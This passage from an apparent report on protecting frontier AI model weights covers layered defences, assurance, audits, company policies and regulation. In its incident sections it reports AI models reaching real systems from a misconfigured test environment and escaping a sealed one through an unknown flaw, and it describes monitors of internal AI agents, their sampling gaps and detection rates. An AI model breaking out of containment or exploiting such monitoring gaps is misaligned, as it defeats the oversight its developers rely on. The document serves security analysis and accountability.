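Q_A and Q_B are the average failure rates of the two systems, and cov is the covariance of their failure rates across attacks. The covariance is positive if the two systems tend to miss the same attacks. If each system tends to catch what the other misses, the covariance is negative, and they fail together less often than independent systems would.

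Suppose the two layers in the first example were each weak against a different tenth of attacks. Each would still let through 10 per cent on average, but the chance that both fail would drop from 6.4 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. A thief who always uses the most effective kind of attack would succeed 1.8 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent. An egress limit and a search for disks at the door complement each other in this way.

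Littlewood and Strigini describe several ways to make layers less alike. The most basic is to separate them from common influences, such as a shared power supply. Designers can also require different designs, in the hope that these will have different flaws. If they know what each layer is bad at, they can do better still by choosing a next layer that is good at it.

The two best products on the market may not be the best pair, since both may miss the same attacks. To find out, a company needs to know how each product performs against each type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that published tests of intrusion detection systems often give only an overall average.

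Results by type of attack also put an upper limit on how often both layers fail together, even if their failures aren't independent. Against any type, the two can't fail together more often than the better layer fails. In the example with complementary layers, the better layer against each type fails 2.2 per cent of the time, so both fail together at most that often.

### Thieves can choose their route

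So far the thief has had to get past every layer on a single path. A real company has many attack paths, and a thief needs only one of them. Suppose there are 20 paths, and the layers on each keep the chance of theft to 0.5 per cent. If a thief can try every path and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 per cent.

Dependence between paths has the opposite effect. If all 20 paths succeeded or failed together, the overall chance of theft would be only 0.5 per cent, because a thief who failed on one would fail on all the others. Without knowing how the paths are related, a company can say only that the chance lies between 0.5 and 10 per cent. The chance may be lower if a failed attempt alerts the security team, who can then block the remaining paths.

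A thief who has studied the company will also pick the path most likely to succeed. If 19 paths each have a 0.1 per cent chance of success and one, perhaps through a contractor's forgotten server, has a 5 per cent chance, the average is about 0.35 per cent. But a thief who knows this and gets only one attempt will choose the server and have a 5 per cent chance of success. Making the other 19 paths completely secure would not change that.

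Some kinds of redundancy give attackers more paths to the weights. A second copy in another city keeps the service running if the first data centre burns down, but it also gives a thief another place to steal from. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with groups of servers that back each other up. If an intruder can corrupt the whole group by taking over one server, every additional server is another way in.

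Littlewood and Strigini defend using probabilities for deliberate attacks, although many security specialists object to using them there at all. They argue that probability is a way of reasoning about what one doesn't know, and defenders don't know what attackers will do, even if the attackers do. They concede that past data provide almost no information about a one-off attack by a hostile government. The formulas are still useful for comparing designs, because a comparison often gives the same result over a wide range of assumed values.

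### Two shared weaknesses at Anthropic

Two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show how apparently separate protections can fail together. Neither was a theft of weights, but both are useful because companies rarely publish this much detail about how their protections failed.

In the July incidents, Claude models reached real computer systems from a test environment that relied largely on a single layer, its configuration. The instructions also set a written boundary of sorts by telling Claude that it had no internet access, but this was true only if the configuration was correct. Because the configuration was wrong, the instructions were too, and Anthropic thinks they may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it had found were real.

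Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model may disobey the new instruction, but a mistake in the network settings doesn't make it false. Anthropic also asks evaluators to check that the environment is sealed before every test and to monitor the network during it. A correct configuration would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models escaped from a sealed test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw.

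Monitoring should have been a separate layer, but for most of these tests Anthropic only had software review a sample of the records afterwards. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked again whether anyone had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic had not answered these questions in its reply to an earlier letter.

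The other case concerns filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers did not learn of conversations the filters would have flagged.

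A single setting controlled both the preventive control and the detective control meant to back it up, so the same failure disabled both. Contractor screening might have been a third layer, but Anthropic had left it to outside vendors, many of which could not have kept out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

One record, the raw transcripts, survived because it did not depend on the setting. Anthropic later had a Claude model read every message people had sent during those 11 months, and staff then examined the most suspicious conversations that weren't part of deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. If weights had been stolen, finding out after 11 months would have been far too late. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems it does not know about are now more likely.

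### Different suppliers

The most direct remedy for shared flaws is to buy the layers from different suppliers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a programme that lets government bodies protect classified data with ordinary commercial products, provided they use two layers. Data that crosses an untrusted network travels through one encrypted tunnel inside another. NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) Threat Prevention* explains that an adversary should never be able to break both tunnels by exploiting a single cryptographic implementation. Thiergart and colleagues call this the NSA's "Rule of Two", and their draft SL5 standard applies it to the links between a developer's sites.

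The NSA used to require that the two products come from different manufacturers, but it now accepts two from the same manufacturer if their code differs significantly. The manufacturer must document what the products have in common, including their operating systems, cryptographic libraries, hardware components and development teams. It must also show that the risk of tampering in the supply chain is no greater than with two manufacturers.

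These questions are worth asking about any pair of products. The NSA accepts different manufacturers as sufficient evidence of independence, but two manufacturers may well use the same open-source library. A developer that wants to keep out states should ask both manufacturers for the details that the NSA requests when a single manufacturer supplies both products.

Even with an ideal pair of products, both layers would use algorithms from the same approved list, which includes AES. This is a sensible compromise, because the weak points are usually in the products rather than in AES, and an obscure second cipher might be weaker.

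The rule adds work because each product needs its own laboratory evaluation, which can take up to six months, and its own supply chain assessment. Staff also have to learn, configure and update two systems instead of one.

Using two different products makes theft harder only if a thief has to defeat both. If a company runs its model on two brands of chip, with half of its servers using each, a thief can attack either one. If each brand independently has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes the weights, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. Using both brands keeps the service running if one of them fails, but it makes theft easier.

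### Different administrators and credentials

Two products from different suppliers are of little use if one person can switch off both. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that an administrator would help a thief. If the same administrator runs both layers, there is a 2 per cent chance of losing both. If each layer has its own administrator and the two don't influence each other, the chance that both would help is 0.04 per cent. However, the chance that at least one would help rises to almost 4 per cent, so separating the roles makes theft more likely if either administrator can reach the weights alone.

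The people who install the equipment can cause the same problem, and the NSA suggests using several outside firms so that none has access to every part. Separating control of the layers requires more staff, and repairs take longer when two people have to agree on them. That delay can be dangerous during an attack, when the security team may need to change both layers within minutes. Some companies therefore keep an emergency account that overrides the separation. This account is also a shared weakness, so its use should set off an alarm that neither administrator can disable.

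Shared credentials can also make otherwise independent layers fail together. If one login opens the server, the key store and the monitoring system, a thief who steals it gets past all three. The NSA therefore wants each encryption layer to have its own user authentication, so that someone who gets through one still faces the other.

Still, a single login system gives staff fewer passwords to lose and lets the security team close a stolen account everywhere at once. A reasonable compromise is to use it for ordinary work and require separate credentials for a few critical systems, such as the one that releases the weights and the one that stores the logs.

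Anthropic's hardening effort in 2026 removed some of these connections by retiring some of the internal services that different systems had shared. The company reassigned engineers and paused features for the effort, which gives some idea of the work and disruption involved in separating interconnected systems.

A simpler change would have helped with the filters. If blocking and logging had had separate settings, the same mistake would still have left a record of the flagged conversations. An alarm for missing logs might also have revealed the problem, since a service with tens of thousands of users should produce some flagged traffic, and this one logged none for 11 months.

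### When another layer makes things worse

The strongest argument against adding layers is that each one adds software, settings and people with access. Knight and Leveson note that even in hardware, redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds components that can fail. Security tools are particularly risky to add. A monitoring program, for example, may need deep access to every server, and a thief who corrupts one of its updates gets that access too.

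In the earlier example with 20 attack paths, suppose a new tool halves the chance of theft on one path but has flaws that open up a new path with a 0.5 per cent chance. The overall chance of theft rises from 9.5 to about 9.8 per cent. If the same tool halves the chance on all 20 paths, the overall chance falls to about 5.4 per cent, even with the new path. A complicated tool that protects against one rare attack is therefore hard to justify, while a simple control that affects many paths, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, usually does more good than harm.

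Extra detection systems also produce extra false alarms. If each of five systems raises 20 a day, the security team has 100 to investigate and may start closing alarms without checking them properly. The five systems then fail together, because the same tired people handle all their alarms.

A company may also take less care over each layer because it has several. Some advocates of N-version programming argued that the individual programs could be less reliable because voting would make up for it, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. The experiments undermine this argument, because voting corrected far fewer errors than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A security team that postpones fixing a known flaw because "the other layers will catch it" also assumes that failures are independent, often without checking what those layers have in common.

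Checking whether layers share a dependency costs less than adding a layer. For each layer, the company can list the software, suppliers, administrators, credentials and settings it depends on, and look for entries that appear more than once. Engineers who design critical hardware similarly search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them. The method finds only the dependencies that somebody thinks to list. For example, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 report.

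## How can a company show that its weight security works?

A company that has removed every shared weakness it can find still has to show that its whole programme works. Compliance means having the controls required by a standard or policy. Assurance is harder to get because it means having good reasons to believe that a security claim holds against the attackers specified in the claim.

A control can exist without operating. For 11 months, Anthropic's biological weapons filters were in place but blocked nothing on its contractors' platforms, and an auditor with a checklist could still have marked them as present. A control can also run as designed and still do little. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors for misbehaving AI agents samples only 0.2 per cent of one category of internal traffic. If ten exchanges in that category were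 harmful, the monitor would have about a 2 per cent chance of examining at least one of them.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The company's stated controls operated over a period of months | Whether those controls would stop a particular attacker |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a systematic process for managing security risks | Whether the risks it chose to accept are tolerable |
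| Common Criteria certificate | A laboratory examined one product against a stated security claim | How the company configures the product and what surrounds it |
| Formal verification | A program meets a mathematical specification under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true and the specification covers the attack |
| Penetration test or red team | A particular attack works, or a particular team failed to find one | What a larger or less restricted team would find |
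| No detected theft | Nobody has noticed a theft | Whether one has happened |

SOC 2 is an audit report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company's managers describe their system and its controls, and an accounting firm tests whether the controls match the description. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period, usually three to twelve months.

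Suppose a company states that a second employee approves every request for access to the weights. An auditor can check a sample of access records to confirm that each has an approval. This could reveal that staff stopped asking for approval during a busy month. It would not show whether the approvers read the requests, and it would miss any attacker who read the weights without creating an access record.

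ISO 27001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages security. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, chooses controls and records why it left others out. Outside auditors return every year and repeat the full assessment every three years. A company could decide that it can't afford to stop foreign intelligence services, record that decision properly and still get its certificate.

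Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had "attempted to broadly align" its weight security with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a similar standard for managing AI. The programme therefore probably has no major gaps in ordinary security. But companies carry out this alignment themselves, and none of the three standards requires a test of whether a thief could get a multi-terabyte file out of the company.

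### Certified products and proved code

Common Criteria, a standard that governments use to evaluate security products, comes closer to assurance because it specifies an attacker. The manufacturer states what the product protects and against which threats, and a licensed laboratory examines the design, tests the product and tries to break it. Evaluators rate possible attacks by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment each would require. The levels from EAL1 to EAL7 describe how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product, so a product with a higher level isn't necessarily more secure.

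Even a thorough evaluation can miss a flaw. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that extracts a secret key from chips made by Infineon, including those in a popular brand of hardware security key. The attacker needs physical access to the device and about €11,000 of equipment. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Hardware security keys are among the controls that protect model weights from phishing, and EUCLEAK does not help an attacker without physical access to the key.

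Formal verification replaces testing with mathematical proof. Its best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart). Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what a mathematical specification requires. The work took about 20 person-years and exposed well over a hundred bugs that testing had missed. Later proofs covered the compiled code on some processors and showed that the kernel keeps programs separate as intended.

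The proofs depend on assumptions. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level assembly code were correct. It didn't cover secrets that leak through timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs on many Intel processors read the kernel's memory. The proof was still valid, but the processors didn't meet its assumptions, and the developers had to add a defence.

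A developer could ask for a proof about the most critical small parts of its security, such as the program that controls access to the weights or the device that counts outgoing data, though it can't prove that the whole company is secure. AI tools are greatly reducing the work needed for such proofs. But the tools don't make the proofs' assumptions any more likely to hold, and someone still has to check that all outgoing traffic passes through the device.

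### Trying to steal the weights

A penetration test covers an agreed set of systems, while a red team acts more like a real attacker. The red team has a goal, such as copying a weights file, and can combine several methods to reach it. If it succeeds, it proves that at least one attack path exists, but a failed attempt is much harder to interpret.

Most tests are much smaller than the attacks that worry frontier developers. A test by four people over three weeks takes 12 person-weeks, while the OC4 operation RAND describes involves 100 people for a year, more than 400 times as much work. Testers also follow rules, so they don't threaten anyone's family or break into suppliers that haven't agreed to take part.

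Small teams can still find a lot if the company helps them. The commentary on the August report describes a three-week exercise in which one employee of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The exercise took about as many people and as much time as an OC2 operation, although an ordinary OC2 attacker wouldn't have had the company's cooperation.

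A company can make a short test more informative by giving the testers an engineer's laptop and login, so that they can spend their three weeks on the inner layers of defence rather than on phishing. The testers can pursue a decoy file so that the test doesn't endanger the real weights. Anthropic's policy log (2026) still lists plans from October 2024 to simulate insider and supply chain attacks with outside experts and to install fake model weights as bait. The company described these plans as non-binding.

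Red teams also measure how long an attack goes unnoticed, which no certificate does. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that its red team had spent about five months inside another federal agency's network before that agency noticed. In the earlier example, a cap of 100 GB a day gave the company 20 days to notice an attacker before all 2 TB of weights were copied out.

Testing one part of a system can create too much confidence in the rest. In Anthropic's February report, an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions by the company's coding agents caught 91 per cent of 187 subtle simulated attacks and 98 to 100 per cent in two smaller sets. But it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second AI model filtered out likely false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the filter, so the 91 per cent figure covers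 only whether the supervisor flags an attack, not whether a person would notice it.

A record without detected thefts is the weakest evidence that a company's weight security works. This evidence is stronger if red teams regularly trigger its alarms, because the company then has some reason to think it would have noticed a real theft.

### Connecting the evidence to a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a security claim to its evidence and assumptions. Engineers developed the method for dangerous industries, where they call it a safety case. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to present a safety case to a regulator.

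An assurance case starts with a precise claim, which the author breaks into subclaims that would together make it true. Each subclaim needs evidence, or smaller subclaims that have evidence. The author also lists every assumption, and reviewers then look for ways the evidence could be correct and the claim still false. An auditor only has to confirm that a control exists, but an assurance case also needs an explanation of why the control would stop the attacker.

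A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been a tick-box exercise full of errors, which left about 40 per cent of the identified hazards open. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A company could easily make the same mistake by assuming its weights are secure because it has never noticed a theft.

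Anthropic already writes arguments of this kind about misaligned AI. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divides the misalignment section into eight claims, several with subclaims, and one of them is that its threat modelling is sufficient. For weight security, the same report mainly lists controls. The February report, however, has a headline claim about weights that can serve as the top-level claim of an assurance case. Anthropic's stronger protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), aim to keep weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft.

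The table sketches such a case.

| Subclaim | Published support | Assumption that needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights is inside the protected systems | Storage restrictions, and a requirement that hosting partners have equivalent controls | No forgotten checkpoint or research copy exists elsewhere |
| Attackers covered by the claim can't take over an account or machine that reads the weights | Hardware keys, approved devices and networks, software allowlisting | These attackers have no zero-day for an approved program |
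| Staff without access can't quietly obtain it | Approval by a second employee | The approver would recognise a bad request |
| The company would stop a theft in progress before the file is out | Egress limits and central monitoring | Detection and response together take less time than the theft |
| The controls keep working between checks | Logs and automated searches for anomalies | No single setting can switch off a control and its alarm |
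| The list of threats is complete | Six categories of attack, from staff devices to physical attacks | Somebody has looked for paths outside the six |

The published material is strongest on stolen logins, where several controls work in different ways and their mechanisms are easy to explain. It is weakest on stopping a theft in progress. Anthropic has not published the size of its egress limit or the results of timed drills, so an outsider can't compare detection time with theft time. There is evidence against the subclaim in the fifth row, because one setting switched off both the biological weapons filters and their logging. That case concerned a different set of controls, but the same company ran them.

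The second row's assumption may become less realistic over time. Anthropic excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attack chains from zero-days, so the claim relies on such groups remaining rare. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story of 5 December 2026, relays a New York Times report on an AI-powered hacking tool called Artex, which US officials link to breaches at several government agencies. If tools like this become widely available, the number of such groups could grow from about ten to a hundred even if Anthropic's controls stay the same.

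### The attackers outside the claim

"Most attackers" means most by number. In the February report, Anthropic excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, the ten or so state-like groups, and sophisticated insiders. These attackers are few, but they include those most capable of stealing a frontier model and perhaps those who want it most.

The last exclusion, for sophisticated insiders, is broader than it sounds. In a footnote, Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This includes people of any skill level, so the claim mainly covers employees who have no legitimate way to get access.

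Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people whom a government had recruited or coerced. On 14 May, version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this in its log as a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it had activated these protections.

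Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened its security requirement just before it had to meet it. The objection is serious because a safety policy should hold even when it becomes inconvenient. In Anthropic's favour, it published the change and a log of what had changed before it released the model. A company that can't stop insiders with access is also more honest if it admits this than if it keeps the old wording. But Anthropic could have kept the wording and delayed the model. It also understated the change by calling it minor, since RAND's experts considered insiders a significant source of risk.

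People later disputed online whether Anthropic met even the narrower standard. The company promises protection against corporate espionage, but it also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models. A critic argued that hundreds of people have the opportunity and a motive to get at the weights, and that many of them are outside Anthropic and have interests opposed to it. If these people count as corporate spies, Anthropic probably can't keep its promise to stop them.

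Anthropic's side answered that these employees count as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy excludes. The critic accepted that it is hard to get all this right, but replied that few readers would guess from the policy that a rival company's employee is an insider. The two sides also disagreed about what "access" means. A technician may be allowed to run operations on the weights but not to copy them to a new machine, and copying them would reasonably count as a breach.

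Anthropic may well have kept to its definitions, but a reader of the public claim would expect more protection than they provide. To write an assurance case, the company would have had to list, for each hosting partner, who can read the weights and what prevents those people from copying them, which would have exposed the gap. Evidence that the partners' controls work would do more to settle the matter than any argument about who is an insider.

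### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Its two anonymous sources placed both companies "at or just below" RAND's security level 3 (SL3), a judgement the newspaper attributed to security reviews. Reuters could not verify the report. Earlier in the year, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

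Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she wants the companies to isolate systems, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the government should require them to do much more.

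Anthropic disputed the account, objecting that RAND had conducted the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

A reviewer without access can study published policies, interview current and former staff and check which services are reachable from the internet. The reviewer can't show that a company has reached a security level, because they can't tell whether the egress limit works or how quickly the security team reacts. Showing that a company hasn't reached a level is easier, because one missing requirement is enough.

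RAND's SL3 covers insiders with significant access, and Anthropic's claim excludes them. Reviewers can therefore conclude from these public documents alone that Anthropic does not claim full SL3 protection. The company might still have most of the measures on RAND's SL3 list, which would fit the description "just below" SL3. Reviewers would need other evidence for OpenAI.

Anthropic's reply that RAND's reviewers saw too little to justify a low rating would apply equally to a high one. In its August report, Anthropic puts nation-state attackers with new zero-day chains out of scope and concedes that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop them. That claim is hard to check from outside, and Anthropic would need to know a good deal about its competitors' defences to make it.

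Reviewers with full access could trace every copy of the weights, read the unredacted list of exceptions, watch a drill and run their own attacks. They would still have to judge whether the company "can likely thwart" a class of operation. RAND's experts disagreed about what the upper levels require, so two competent teams could rate the same evidence differently. A published rating is much more useful if it comes with the claim the reviewers tested and the access they had.

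### What the companies promise

Anthropic's commitments have become less absolute. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models could help expert teams make novel biological weapons or could dramatically speed up AI research. It says it cannot commit to this unilaterally, because if a careful company paused, careless ones would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) has revised the policy several times since, most recently with version 3.4 in July.

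Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels for different dangerous capabilities, from around SL2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction to around SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are also recommendations to the whole field, and whether the company adopts them may depend on whether others do.

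OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists security controls by type instead of using RAND's levels. OpenAI must have these controls in place before it deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. They include regular checks by outside auditors and public summaries "where appropriate". For "Critical" capability, the next category up, OpenAI would stop further development until it has specified adequate controls. It can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards.

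A thief who wants a model with a particular capability will steal it from whichever company guards it worst, so it makes some sense to treat strong security as an industry-wide goal. This argument is weaker for a company whose model is well ahead of the others, since a thief can't get the same capability elsewhere. Better security at one company also does not make theft easier at others, although it may slow that company down.

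DeepMind's promise is the easiest to check against an outside scale, and OpenAI's is the most explicit about auditors. Anthropic has the most developed system for explaining itself. It promises Risk Reports every three to six months and, for models that can greatly accelerate AI research, a review by at least one "disinterested external party". None of the three tells the public exactly what evidence would show that its weights are safe from a named class of attacker.

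### Showing evidence without helping thieves

Cryptographers can publish everything about a cipher except the key, but a company cannot separate the secret parts of its security programme so cleanly. Thieves could use the exact egress limit to plan a slow theft, or a list of staff who can bypass two-party control to choose whom to bribe. Companies therefore have good reasons to withhold the same details that outsiders would need to check whether the security works.

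A public security report could help future AI models evade monitoring, as well as help thieves. According to the commentary, Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its AI monitoring out of the public August report to keep them out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn how to avoid the monitors.

A company can let trusted reviewers see everything and publish only their conclusions. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal stress-testing team all the text it had redacted and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Readers can't see the redacted text, but they at least know that someone outside the company considered it reasonable to hide.

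Reviewers with private information sometimes disagree with the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined another part of Anthropic's February 2026 report using non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Favourable reviews are more believable because Anthropic was willing to allow an unfavourable one.

The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer's reputation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's October review, was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But readers don't see the reviews a company vetoes, so a published series may leave out the most critical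 ones. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms, after Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators.

None of these reviews tested weight security. A reviewer who did so would need experience with state-level attacks and might need a security clearance, because the best information on how states steal things is classified. Rosen has called for the government to share classified threat assessments and specialised expertise with AI companies. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already let American and British government researchers examine their models, classifiers and training data to test the safeguards against misuse. To review weight security, these researchers would also need to see how the companies defend their buildings and networks. A foreign partner's researchers might then be less welcome, and companies may hesitate to reveal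 their weaknesses to any government that also employs hackers.

Giving reviewers full access also creates a new risk, because their notes would be very useful to a thief. To reduce that risk, reviewers could work on the company's premises and machines and take away only the agreed report. They also need to be independent of the people they review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust is separate from management and elects some of the company's directors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said on 4 December that independent evaluators should have access to developers' internal systems.

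Companies could also publish more of their test results without describing their defences. They could state how many red-team exercises they ran, how large the teams were, how many teams reached a decoy file and how long detection took. CISA could describe its five-month intrusion in detail because it didn't name the agency. A frontier developer would find it harder to stay anonymous, but it could publish its results after fixing the flaws that the exercises found.

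### What the rules require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures it takes against them. The law doesn't set a security level or require an independent security audit. But it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that exaggerates its weight security could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

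SB 53 allows redactions for reasons such as cybersecurity, but the developer must describe and justify them and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole a company's best model, the company might not have to report the theft under the law until someone was hurt.

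The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can choose to meet this duty by following the 2025 Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside non-state attackers. An appendix lists ways to check whether the goal has been met, such as independent security reviews and red teaming, but signatories may use alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

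This is close to the start of an assurance case, since it ties the controls to named attackers. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them, even if no one has been hurt. The AI Office can see material that the public can't, which partly solves the secrecy problem if its staff can judge that material. A well-written framework is not much evidence by itself. METR (2025) has published a sample framework, drawn mainly from the chapter, with placeholders that a company could fill in without anyone having tested its network by attacking it.

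In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 adds outside auditors, but only by voluntary agreement. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply. If those standards only require auditors to check that controls exist, the audits will produce more evidence of compliance. Auditors would need permission to try to steal the weights to learn whether they are safe from a particular attacker.

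## Can the remaining risk of theft be put into numbers?

Even auditors with that permission would provide only evidence. A company often needs a probability of theft to decide how much to spend on security and whether to train a model whose theft could be disastrous.

Residual risk combines the probability that a named class of attacker obtains usable weights within a stated period with the harm that would follow. A figure such as "a 5 per cent risk of theft" means little unless the attacker and the period are given. It would be alarming for lone amateurs this month, but remarkably good for OC5 operations over the model's whole life. A break-in that yields only a third of the file, or an encrypted copy without the key, doesn't count as obtaining usable weights, because the thief has no working model.

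The harm from a theft is harder to estimate than its probability. It depends on who has the weights, so a company needs separate estimates for criminals and for states. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If a model cost $500 million, a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft would put $25 million of that investment at risk each year. But if a thief used the model to help build a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company and would not appear in its accounts.

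### How safe is "likely"?

RAND's security levels use words such as "likely", which other people have tried to replace with numbers. In one online discussion, "state-proof" meant an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of avoiding theft in a single year is the square root of 0.8 or 0.9, which leaves a 5 to 11 per cent chance of theft per year. A company that met this standard for five years would have a 23 to 43 per cent chance of losing its weights.

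AI 2027's *Security Forecast* sets a standard that sounds stricter but covers a much shorter period. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defending against the matching class of operation when the attackers are trying to steal the weights in under two months. If attackers made 12 such attempts in a row over two years, and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 46 per cent. If every attempt failed or succeeded for the same reason, the probability would stay at 5 per cent. A system that meets the 95 per cent standard could therefore be far safer or far less safe than the "state-proof" one.

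These are definitions, and nobody has shown that a real company meets either of them.

### RAND's scores from 1 to 5

The closest thing to published estimates for weight theft is a table of RAND's scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for how feasible each of 38 attack vectors is for each class of operation. Experts gave initial scores, commented on the revised ones and then argued about them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so each final score is a rough "center of mass" of opinion. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

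RAND used the scores mainly as a threshold. If a vector scored above 1 for some class of operation, RAND included measures against it in the benchmark for the matching security level. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needs to defend against those eight only if it wants to stop states.

RAND's scores only rank attacks by feasibility, so multiplying them along an attack path does not give the probability of a theft. An attack scored 4 is more feasible than one scored 2, but not necessarily twice as likely to succeed. Suppose a path has five steps, each with a score of 3. Reading 3 out of 5 as 60 per cent gives a 7.8 per cent chance of success, while reading it as the midpoint of the scale, 50 per cent, gives 3.1 per cent. RAND's method provides no basis for choosing between these readings.

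Even if RAND's scores were better calibrated, they would not measure a frontier developer's remaining risk of theft. Each score covers a single step, which counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. RAND assumes that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus any particular defence that the attack consists of defeating, so the scores ignore the other controls that a frontier developer adds. Each score also combines the chance that the weakness exists, the attacker's ability to exploit it and the attacker's willingness to accept the cost and risk. That willingness depends on the alternatives, because an attacker who can succeed with a phishing email has little reason to stage an armed break-in.

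The OC3 scores are also a problem because the class includes criminal hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and RAND scored each vector for whichever of them is best at it. Multiplying those scores would describe an attacker with a criminal hacker's skills, an insider's access and a terrorist's willingness to use force, who may not exist.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, and more about hacking than about bribery, physical access or suppliers. They mostly agreed that nobody knew what the scores for AI-specific attacks should be. The scores are therefore least reliable for states, the attackers that worry frontier developers most.

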